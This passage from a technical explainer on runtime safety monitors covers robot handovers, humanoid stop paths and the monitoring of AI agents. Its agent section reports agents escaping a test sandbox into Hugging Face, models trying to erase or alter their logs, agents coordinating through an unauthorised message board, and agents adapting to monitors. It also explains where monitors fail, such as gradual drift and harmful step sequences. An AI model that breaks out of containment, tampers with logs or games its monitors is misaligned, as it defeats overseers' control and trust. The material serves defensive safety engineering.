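- the obstacle is at least half as far away again as the handover condition requires;
- readings and commands have arrived on time throughout those two seconds; and
- the alarm came from the limit check and not from a residual.

A technician needs to check the robot after a residual alarm, because some faults, such as weak brakes, produce no residual while the robot stands still. The monitor should also count automatic returns to the learned controller and wait for a person after, say, three in ten minutes.

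Jäger and colleagues use the plant's state, rather than a fixed dwell time, to decide when to return control to the learned controller. They return it when the robot is close to the path and pointing nearly along it, within a region where they have proved that the fallback is stable. This avoids needless waiting, but the proof doesn't cover what the learned controller does next. They injected five to ten faults in each setting, yet one setting had 28 handovers, probably because control went back and forth during some faults or because false alarms triggered some handovers.

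A dwell time must also be longer than a change takes to show up in the measurements. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, applied this rule to a mobile phone cell that two programs adjusted every 5 seconds. One program reserved more radio capacity for urgent traffic when messages were late. The other saved energy by cutting the cell's total capacity when some of it was idle, but it treated the reserved capacity as waste and removed it, which could make the messages late again.

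Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added an arbiter that rejected a change if the reserved shares would exceed the total capacity, if the same setting had changed in the last 8 seconds, or if the change was too small to matter. They set the 8-second dwell time just above their rounded estimate of 7 seconds for the whole loop. That estimate combines the programs' 5-second period, about a second for measurement, and a median of 264.7 ms to deliver a change to the base station. The 5-second period accounts for most of the delay, although they call delivery the bottleneck. Halving the period would save 2.5 seconds, compared with about 0.13 seconds for halving the delivery time.

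With the arbiter, swings in total capacity shrank from 8.4 to 0.4 of the cell's 51 resource blocks. Ordinary traffic missed its speed target in 0.3% of measurements, down from 40%, but urgent traffic exceeded its delay limit in 93%, up from 85%.

The experiment is weak evidence for the dwell time, which caused only 11 of the 548 rejections. The arbiter rejected the other 537 changes because the shares would have exceeded the total capacity. Both programs followed fixed rules, and the radio link was simulated, so the results don't show how learned controllers would behave.

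### When the link or the monitor fails

Designers have to choose in advance whether the plant should stop, hold its position or continue in a reduced mode when part of the safety system fails. The example robot stops if its monitor crashes or its readings are too old, and it slows down if its clocks may be wrong. It can continue if it loses the link to a remote maintenance server, because the safety check doesn't use that server.

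Holding position suits a plant that is safe where it is but needs power to stay there, such as an arm carrying a heavy part. The fallback should not repeat the last command, because if that command was full acceleration, repeating it for half a second would add 1 m/s to the robot's speed.

A reduced mode needs a working component to enforce it. The robot's motor drive could limit the speed to 0.3 m/s. At that speed the robot needs about 7 cm to stop, including the delay but not sensor noise. If the monitor has failed, though, nothing will trigger the stop. The low speed then only makes a collision less harmful, since the robot has about a fortieth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s. That might be acceptable in an empty warehouse, but not in a hospital corridor.

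The monitor also needs a time limit for declaring a link lost. A short limit causes needless stops after brief gaps, but a long one uses up the delay budget because the robot keeps moving while the monitor waits.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Many industrial machines stop safely when their power is cut, but a walking robot falls over and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, the robot has to keep its balance, which takes power, sensors and working software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m work area. When someone crosses a light curtain, a row of light beams along the open side of the area, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a stop message by radio.

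| Step in the stop path | Time | Safety-rated components? |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| An input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| The radio message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Yes, up to the robot's receiver |
| The robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms | No |
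| The balancing software brings the robot to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | No |

Most of the delay occurs inside the robot, where an ordinary computer receives the message and the manufacturer's balancing software then has to stop the robot without a fall. Neither step has a safety rating. For comparison, Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, cite a Siemens emergency-stop design in which two switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that those switches will fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. Nobody has such a figure for the balancing software, so the complete stop path can't be certified, however good the light curtain is.

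Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, but this includes only 39 ms for the radio message. With the full 192 ms that the system allows before it declares the link lost, the total is 1.27 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so the extra delay adds about 25 cm to the distance needed between the curtain and the danger. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which increases that distance further.

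The team tested link failures by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in every trial. With only twelve trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

The recoverable set of a walking robot also changes with every step. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and triggers the stop before that becomes impossible. This could prevent some falls, but the monitor's predictions come from data and aren't guaranteed to be correct. The handover would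 then depend on two unverified components, the monitor and the balancing software.

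## Monitoring AI agents that have no physical model

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as programs that edit files, run commands or send messages. The plant is the set of computers and accounts that the agent can change. No physical law predicts which file a competent agent should edit next, so a monitor has no equivalent of the robot's speed equation. It has to learn normal behaviour from past runs, which may become a poor guide when the task, the instructions or the model version changes.

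The table lists six industrial methods and the assumption behind each.

| Method | Assumption | Does an agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | A working program sends signals at regular intervals | Only if the software around the agent sends them |
| Hard limits on actions | Every action passes a point the monitor controls, and someone can define what is forbidden | Often, for single actions |
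| Independent measurement of effects | The monitored system can't alter the measurements | Yes, if another machine records the effects |
| Control charts | Normal behaviour stays the same | Rarely for long |
| CUSUM | The healthy average is known, and samples are roughly independent | Rarely, because each action depends on earlier ones |
| Redundancy | Copies fail independently | Not if they share a model |

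### Heartbeats and hard limits

An agent's actions are too irregular to serve as heartbeats. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed 65 gaps between a small language model's actions as it fixed bugs. The median gap was 1.53 seconds, but the longest, during a slow software test, was 15.87 seconds. An agent that waits for a person's approval may pause for much longer. The program that runs the agent should therefore send the heartbeat.

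A heartbeat also doesn't reveal that an agent is stuck in a loop. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) raises an alarm when an agent stays in the same state for five or more steps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a counter that goes up each time the monitor can't yet decide whether the agent has kept a rule. For example, a rule that a backup must follow every deletion stays undecided until the backup happens.

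Hard limits transfer better because the monitor has to predict what one action will do, not which action the agent should choose. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, calculates the state the call would produce, and allows the call only if the policy permits that state. For example, if an agent may pay out at most £500 a day and has already paid £450, the monitor blocks a request to pay £80 because it would bring the total to £530. The calculation is much harder when the tool call runs an arbitrary program.

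*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate control layer for robot agents in 1,000 randomised simulations. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that checked actions beforehand did about as well. Problems that developed during an action were harder to handle, but the layer reduced the share of cases in which the agent carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

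A limit also covers only the routes its designers thought of. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a shared server that supplied software packages. OpenAI now puts separate network controls around each agent's environment and around the whole cluster, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out.

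A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step can look acceptable while the steps together produce a result nobody would approve.

### Comparing reported changes with logged changes

A monitor can compare what an agent reports with what another machine records. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a billing program. It works on one computer, but the project's files are on a separate server, which records every change made from the agent's account in a log the agent can't change.

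| File | Agent's report | Server's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | Changed | Changed | The report is correct |
| `test_billing.py` | Changed | Unchanged | The change failed, or the report is wrong |
| `access.cfg` | Not mentioned | Changed | The agent left it out, or a tool changed it automatically |
| `cache.tmp` | Not mentioned | Changed | Running the tests normally creates this file |

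The three mismatches serve as a residual. A file has either changed or not, so sensor noise isn't a problem and one mismatch can be enough for an alarm. If `access.cfg` controls who can log in, the monitor should pause the agent at once.

Harmless mismatches still cause false alarms. If the agent does 200 tasks a day and one in 20 leaves an unreported temporary file, the monitor raises ten false alarms a day. Engineers can list the expected temporary files, but they should keep the list short, because the monitor ignores everything on it.

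Clock errors of a few milliseconds matter if the monitor needs the order of events, as the experiment with language model servers showed, but not if it compares complete lists at the end of a task.

The comparison tests only whether the agent's report is accurate, so it won't flag an agent that deletes every test and says so. If the agent says it fixed `billing.py` but introduced a new error, the file names in the report and the log still match, so the server should also record the files' contents. Messages sent over the network never reach the file server, so the monitor needs a network log to detect them.

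The log must also be complete. The first version of Modgil's logging program ran only after successful tool calls, so it never recorded a failed command. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* relies on a log that accepts new entries and reveals any change to old ones, but such a log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, which is a practical reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors use.

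### Control charts with a moving baseline

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement goes outside limits calculated from normal operation. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies the method to groups of agents that learn from each other.

The researchers simulated five agents, each with its own memory, that asked each other questions from a set of 50. The correct answers to 40 questions stayed the same, and the answers to the other ten changed from time to time. In each round, the researchers converted the agents' answers into numbers and measured how much they differed between agents and between rounds. They then reduced the state of the whole group to one number per round and plotted it.

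When the limits were calculated from rounds 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 rounds eliminated most of them.

The moving limits had a different weakness, as they could miss a gradual change. Helm and colleagues made one agent start giving useless answers to many questions from round 400. When the change took 10 rounds, the chart detected it clearly. When it took 800 rounds, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden change.

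The chart can detect a sudden, permanent change only until the new behaviour fills the reference data, which takes 200 rounds here. Any moving reference has this limit, including a CUSUM that takes its healthy average from recent data. A CUSUM with a fixed average instead adds up the deviations caused by legitimate learning until it raises a false alarm.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every hostile change, but prove the weakness only for charts with moving limits. Their proof assumes that healthy measurements are independent and don't drift, which they admit was untrue even in their simulation. They also calculated each round's number using data from later rounds, which a live monitor wouldn't have. The chart also doesn't show which agent has changed.

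A baseline built for one kind of task can also fail on another. *Automata from Agent Traces* learned its alarm rules from past runs, partly from how often an agent returned to earlier states, and tested them on recordings of other runs.

| Tasks | Alarms that were correct | Failures detected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first set | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
| Airline customer service | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 |
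| Retail customer service | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| Coding, second set | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because its lift, shown in the last column, is only 1.02. Lift normally means how many times more often an alarm is correct than a random guess would be. This value therefore implies that about 84% of the runs in the first set failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often. Only the airline rules did noticeably better than chance.

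Engineers could keep a fixed baseline for each combination of model version, instructions and task type, and replace it only after a person has reviewed the new behaviour. This prevents the baseline from adjusting automatically to a slow change. However, three model versions, four sets of instructions and ten task types need 120 baselines, and some will be based on very few runs.

### Clock time against sample count

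The robot's sensors produce 50 readings a second, so a monitor can measure time in either seconds or samples. For an agent, this choice can determine whether the monitor works.

Modgil studied a monitor that kept a "frustration" score for a coding agent. The score rose when actions went badly and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. He replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions each and changed only the time between actions.

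| Time between actions | Runs that reached the alarm level | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 s or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agent took the same actions in every row. The alarm stayed on almost constantly at a fast pace and never sounded at a slow one.

A simpler score that Modgil also tested shows why. It adds 0.15 for every action that produces an error, has the same half-life and raises an alarm at 0.7. If errors come 1.5 seconds apart, the score barely decays between them, and the fifth error brings it to 0.74. If they come 60 seconds apart, the score decays by 24% between errors and levels off at 0.62, so the alarm never sounds even if every action fails. The number of actions needed to recover also depends on the pace. From its maximum of 1, the score takes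 77 seconds without errors to fall to 0.7. At 1.5 seconds per action, that is about 50 actions, more than most of the runs contained.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) changes only when a sample arrives. Modgil's version added 1 for each error, subtracted 0.1 for each action and raised an alarm at 1. Two errors in a row raise the sum from 0 to 1.8, whether they are one second or ten minutes apart. In all 20 runs, the same actions triggered alarms at every pace.

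Consistent alarms aren't necessarily useful. The CUSUM apparently raised a median of 26 alarms per run, so it too was on for much of the time. The share of actions that produced errors ranged from 9% to 64% across runs, so subtracting 0.1 per action was too little to stop the sum from climbing. CUSUM solves the timing problem, but it still needs a realistic estimate of the average error rate when the agent is healthy.

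Modgil found that an alarm sounded at most three times per run if it was triggered only when the score rose past the threshold, and not while it stayed there. But the alarms didn't match the moments when people thought someone should step in. He could test this on only one run with human labels, and in his earlier work three trained reviewers agreed on such moments barely more often than chance.

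The first version of the paper claimed that real coding agents work at the pace at which the alarm stays on, but he has since corrected this. His timings came from a small model on small projects. A later comparison found that larger models in a commercial tool acted more slowly, and their shorter sessions ended before the score reached its maximum.

A monitor that only counts samples cannot detect a long silence, because an agent that does nothing for an hour adds no samples. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which also counts steps, points out that checking whether information is still fresh in physical time requires time stamps. For example, the monitor needs a clock if a person's approval expires after ten minutes. An agent monitor can use CUSUM to detect repeated errors and a clock to detect expiry and silence.

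### Redundant agents

In a set of three speed sensors, two can outvote a faulty third because sensors usually fail separately. Three copies of one language model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake when given the same instructions. As with the robot's reference controller, disagreement does not always mean an error, because two agents can correctly repair a program in different ways.

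Copies may also influence each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. Agents that are supposed to check each other should therefore not share any storage or network service that lets them exchange messages.

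### When the agent adapts to the monitor

Unlike a worn brake, an AI agent might behave differently because a monitor is watching it, for example if its training rewarded it for passing checks or if it can read the monitor's rules. If it does, a detection rate measured earlier may no longer apply. Designers can prepare for this by assuming that the agent knows the rules, and by keeping both the measurements and the power to stop the agent out of its reach.

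Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a monitor on that assumption. An attacker tried to cause security violations while an agent worked through up to 24 tasks. The attacker knew the monitor's exact rule and could see its current value. After each task, the monitor calculated

```
M = average over r of  (r/p)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p))^(t − K)
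```

where *K* is the number of violations in *t* tasks, *p* is the highest violation rate considered normal, and *r* runs through a range of higher rates. *M* grows when a higher rate explains the record better. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 50%, each violation multiplies that term by 5 and each clean task multiplies it by 0.56. The monitor stops the agent permanently when *M* reaches a set limit. With a limit of 20, the chance of ever stopping a healthy agent is at most 1 in 20, provided its violation rate never exceeds *p*.

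| Average over 48 matched deployments | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Tasks carried out | 24.00 | 12.21 |

Violations fell by 68%, but the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, so the agents also did about half as much work. Violations per task fell by 38%, from 0.50 to 0.31. If the rate had stayed at 0.50, the shorter deployments alone would have reduced violations to about 6.1, so roughly 70% of the improvement came from doing fewer tasks. An emergency stop is meant to prevent violations by ending work early, but that part of the improvement doesn't mean the agents worked more safely.

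A version of the monitor that considered only one higher rate allowed 4.71 violations. Neither version raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without an attack, but with so few deployments, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

Singh also proves an upper bound on violations above the normal rate, which holds however the attacker adapts. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is weak for short deployments. With a 5% false-alarm limit and a normal violation rate of 17%, the bound allows about 10 extra violations in 24 tasks and about 120 in 2,400.

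The guarantee requires a reliable record of whether each task ended in a violation. Singh's benchmark tasks came with a scoring program that could check this, but most real work has no such program. The monitor also can't undo a violation that happened before the alarm, so an action that could cause serious harm the first time it is taken needs a hard limit as well.

### What developers report

Developers have described several systems that monitor agents from outside. In one, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but we don't know how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed. The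 monitor checked sessions afterwards, so it couldn't prevent an action.

A newer OpenAI monitor reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Before restoring limited access to a model that had misbehaved, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions where the misbehaviour occurred. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before and missed only minor ones, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

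The Hugging Face incident shows that an alarm is of little use without a handover. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to stop.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. At Modgil's median pace, an agent could take about 2,350 actions in that hour. OpenAI is also developing an automatic stop for when nobody responds.

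OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which isn't an independent measurement because the agent itself produces it. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host computers and alarms on network traffic, which don't depend on what the agent writes.

A configuration error gave Anthropic's models internet access during cybersecurity tests, and neither the company nor its testing partner noticed until Anthropic added more monitoring. Anthropic says that watching the test logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. If a test should have no internet access, a separate machine can raise an alarm at any outside connection without learning a baseline of normal traffic.

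eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company has since added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation. But Anthropic also says that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nobody outside the company can check its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because it hasn't released the logs.

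## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A broken monitor can look like a working one until a real fault occurs, so engineers have to cause faults on purpose and measure how the monitor responds. They should start with recordings and finish with a moving robot, because it is safer to find a wrong threshold in a recording.

Each test should provide as many of these measurements as it can:

- false alarms per hour of fault-free operation;
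- missed faults, meaning faults that raise no alarm within a time limit set before the test;
- the distribution of detection delay, including the longest delays;
- the smallest remaining safety margin, which on the robot is the distance to the obstacle once the robot has stopped.

A short delay before braking doesn't guarantee that the robot stops far from an obstacle. Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at a steady 2 m/s. If a fault begins 1.25 m from the wall and braking starts 100 ms later, the robot stops 5 cm from the wall. If a fault begins 4 m away and braking starts after 400 ms, it stops 2.2 m from the wall.

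### Replaying healthy recordings

The team first feeds recorded messages into the real monitor, with a recorder on the enable wire in place of the motor drive. The messages need their original arrival times as well as their time stamps, so that the buffer handles the same late and out-of-order data. They should come from recordings that the team did not use to choose the thresholds.

The team records the longest computing time and the false alarms per hour for each speed, load and floor, because an overall average could hide that the monitor raises an alarm on every ramp. A replay can't show what happens after an alarm, because the recorded robot keeps driving whatever the monitor does.

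### Causing each fault

The team then causes each kind of failure that the monitor has to handle. A foam block can stand in for the wall.

| Failure | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fault | Cut the power to the controller's computer, or corrupt its commands | The robot stops |
| Sensor fault | Hold the speed reading at 1.2 m/s, or add a slowly growing error | A residual raises an alarm |
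| Actuator fault | Limit the braking force to half, for the fallback too | An alarm sounds during ordinary braking, before an emergency |
| Unsafe command | Command full acceleration towards the foam block | The robot stops before touching it |
| Unfamiliar input | Put a sheet of glass in the robot's path | The robot stops before touching it |
| Late or missing output | Delay the commands by 50 ms, then block them | An alarm sounds at the chosen time limit |

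The team should vary the size of the fault, the robot's speed and the moment the fault begins. For each trial, it should record whether the monitor missed the fault, how long detection took and how much margin remained. An unsafe command is hardest to handle when the robot only just meets the handover condition, because it has no spare distance.

Unusual sequences of events also need testing. Regenie and colleagues report that stress tests on NASA's F-8 used sequences that designers often don't consider, and that most of the problems these tests exposed involved restarting the system. Earlier tests had found that the F-8 failed to switch to its backup after two failures on an input data line. A test that ends when the alarm sounds would miss a handover problem like this.

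### Setting the delay and the clock error

Some faults appear only at one particular timing, so testers need to be able to set the delay, message loss and clock offset. The testers of the AFTI/F-16, the fighter with unsynchronised computers, could at first neither set nor measure the skew between the computers. The skew changed from one test to the next, so when an anomaly appeared, they had to repeat the test until it happened again. They later added a way to adjust the skew.

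A similar problem on the robot would waste a lot of time. Suppose a bug appears only when the controller's 20 ms cycle starts within a particular 0.5 ms part of the monitor's cycle. If the timing is random, each run has a 1 in 40 chance of triggering the bug, and the team needs 119 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a repair, it needs another 119 clean runs for the same confidence. If the team can move the start of the cycle in 0.5 ms steps, 40 runs cover every case, and one run at the setting that triggered the bug can check the repair.

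The number of combinations grows quickly. Forty timings, five speeds and six kinds of failure make 1,200 runs, which take ten hours at half a minute each. An automatic test can practically run these overnight. On the AFTI/F-16, the worst skew was hard to predict for each flight condition, and the number of combinations discouraged engineers from testing them all.

A small computer between the robot's network switch and its monitor can delay, drop or reorder messages and change their time stamps. Useful settings include:

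- delays just below and just above the buffer depth and the 100 ms limit on data age;
- bursts of lost messages as well as single losses;
- extra delay in one direction only, which makes the estimated clock offset wrong;
- clock offsets of 1 ms and 10 ms, and a sudden jump.

The team runs each setting with and without a fault and records all four measurements. The team should find the setting at which the monitor no longer meets its requirements, then check that the robot slows down or stops before reaching that point.

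### Disconnecting the monitor and stopping the robot

Next, the team disconnects the monitor's power, network cable and enable wire, one at a time. It also freezes the monitor's program with the output left switched on. The robot should brake every time. The team counts any failure to brake as a missed fault. In the other trials, it records the delay before braking and the remaining margin.

The last test is a complete stop on real hardware from top speed, with a full load and a low battery, on the most slippery floor the robot will meet. Simulation can't replace this test, since Jäger and colleagues' 50 ms prediction worked in simulation but failed on the physical robot.

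To find which steps delay a stop, the team needs to put the whole stop on one timeline. For their humanoid robot, Ding and colleagues combined high-speed video with logs from the safety controller, network and robot. They also marked each delay in their budget as specified by a manufacturer, configured by engineers or measured. The specified and configured figures are assumptions until someone measures them.

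The plan is to run 20 to 30 trials of each situation, such as a person crossing the light curtain while the robot walks or picks up a cube. The results reported so far cover the timings and the link failure trials, but not the rate of needless stops or how stopping distance varies with speed.

### How much a clean record proves

If the monitor's true failure probability is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

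```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the monitor fails at most 1% of the time. The approximation slightly overstates the bound when there are few trials. For the 12 link failure trials on the humanoid, it gives 25% instead of the exact 22%.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to support a bound of 1%. If the team repairs the monitor after a failure, it should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different monitor.

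The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Replaying one recording 300 times through a program that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Three hundred stops on dry concrete don't support any bound for a wet floor. Engineers can test only the faults they think of, so the bound doesn't cover the others.

Testing alone can't confirm the lowest failure rates that designers are allowed to claim. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, limits those claims. For a single, relatively complex system, designers can claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands if it rarely has to act, or one per billion hours if it acts often or continuously.

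Confirming these figures would take 300,000 trials or three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from data on the components. They usually can't calculate such a rate for design errors, so the standard allows designers to claim they have met the target if they have met all the standard's requirements.

### Why multiplying failure rates gives the wrong answer

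Testing the controller and the monitor separately could get around the 3/*n* limit if their failures are independent. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command on one trip in 1,000 and the monitor can't detect the obstacle on one trip in 100. Only with independent failures can these rates be multiplied to give one accident in 100,000 trips. The next table shows 100,000 trips with the same two failure rates and a monitor that can't detect glass.

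| Type of trip | Trips | Dangerous commands | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past a glass door | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| All others | 99,000 | 50 | 0 |

There are 50 accidents instead of one, because the controller also has trouble with glass. If *c* and *m* are the probabilities that the controller and the monitor fail in a given situation, then

```
P(accident) = average of (c × m)
            = (average of c) × (average of m) + covariance of c and m
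```

The averages are over all the situations the robot meets. The covariance is positive when the same situations are difficult for both the controller and the monitor. It is negative when the monitor works best in the situations where the controller fails most, and multiplying the two average failure rates then overestimates the chance that both fail. The formula assumes that nothing else, such as shared hardware, links the two failures within a situation.

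Coverage is the share of the controller's dangerous situations in which the monitor prevents an accident. Here it is only 50%, although the monitor works on 99% of trips. Coverage can also change even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose further training of the controller eliminates the 50 dangerous commands on other trips but adds 10 at glass doors. The controller now issues 60 dangerous commands instead of 100, but accidents rise from 50 to 60 and coverage falls to zero.

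### What further training did in a 2022 simulation

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in simulated city driving. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor with a separate LiDAR and no learned parts could trigger emergency braking. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations.

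The car first drove each trip without the monitor, usually until it crashed. The simulator then repeated the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor could brake earlier, a false alarm might slow the car and remove the hazard being tested. The drawback is that the test could not show accidents caused by false alarms, such as another car hitting this one from behind.

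The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
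| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth version of the controller crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. With twice the vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by an average of 39% across the four traffic levels.

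Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. If nearly all of the 600 trips at each traffic level ended in a crash, the fall in coverage is far too large to be chance. The 18% increase is less certain, because on the same assumption it is only about 1.6 times its standard error. However, the change was in the same direction at all four levels.

With the monitor, the fifth version crashed less often than the first at every traffic level, so training didn't always make the monitored car less safe. The monitor prevented crashes with all five versions.

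The crash rates are now mainly of historical interest. Even the fifth version crashed every two to three and a half kilometres on its own, far more often than any car on the road. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Engineers need to measure coverage with the controller they intend to use. This follows from the covariance formula, so it doesn't depend on the simulator Terrosi and colleagues used.

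### When to test again

The probability of an accident depends on how often each situation occurs and how likely the controller and the monitor are to fail in it. A change to any of these can invalidate old results.

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | The kinds of danger, and how sharply the robot accelerates and brakes | Healthy runs, and the new controller with the monitor |
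| New sensor or sensor software | Noise, delay and blind spots | All tests, with new thresholds |
| New network switch or extra traffic | Delay, message loss and clock error | Timing tests and the complete stop |
| New brakes or tyres, or a heavier load | Stopping distance and the plant model | Healthy runs, actuator faults and the complete stop |
| New building | Floors, obstacles and how often each situation occurs | Healthy runs, unfamiliar inputs and the controller with the monitor |
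| New monitor program or thresholds | Any of the monitor's decisions | All tests |

The robot's handover condition still holds after retraining because it allows for any command, but the measured coverage and false alarm rate may not.

The team can make retesting easier by keeping every recording that revealed a problem and replaying it after each change. Engineers call this regression testing, and the new software part of IEC 61508 adds requirements for it, according to IEC (2026).

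Parts wear out even when nobody changes anything. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* cites European recommendations for machinery that call for a diagnostic test at least once a year at one common safety level and at least once a month at the next level up. The robot could run a quick test at the start of every shift, with the monitor withholding its pulses and checking that the motor drive does not move.

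### What the standards require

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Independence requirements apply to both equipment and people. IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016), for the process industry, requires enough separation that the ordinary control system can't compromise the safety system. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), for road vehicles, requires an analysis of failures that could affect several components together. According to IEC, the new hardware part of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures. The 2025 draft also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a system. For the robot, someone other than the monitor's designer should judge the results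 and preferably also choose the faults.

The main concept for reaction time is process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61508 requires the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time to reach a safe state to be shorter than the process safety time. ISO 26262 has a similar concept, the fault tolerant time interval.

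This rule can be too strict for a moving machine. If a robot is driving at a steady 2 m/s and a wall is 1.32 m ahead, it will hit the wall in 0.66 seconds unless it brakes. With the 150 ms delay and one second of braking, it takes 1.15 seconds to stop, but it still stops 2 cm short of the wall because it slows down as it brakes, so comparing distances gives the right answer. The consultancy Kenexis reports that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing the term with "maximum equipment response time" because people have used it so inconsistently.

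ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the closest match to the Simplex arrangement. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-stage assurance for complex or unverified functions.

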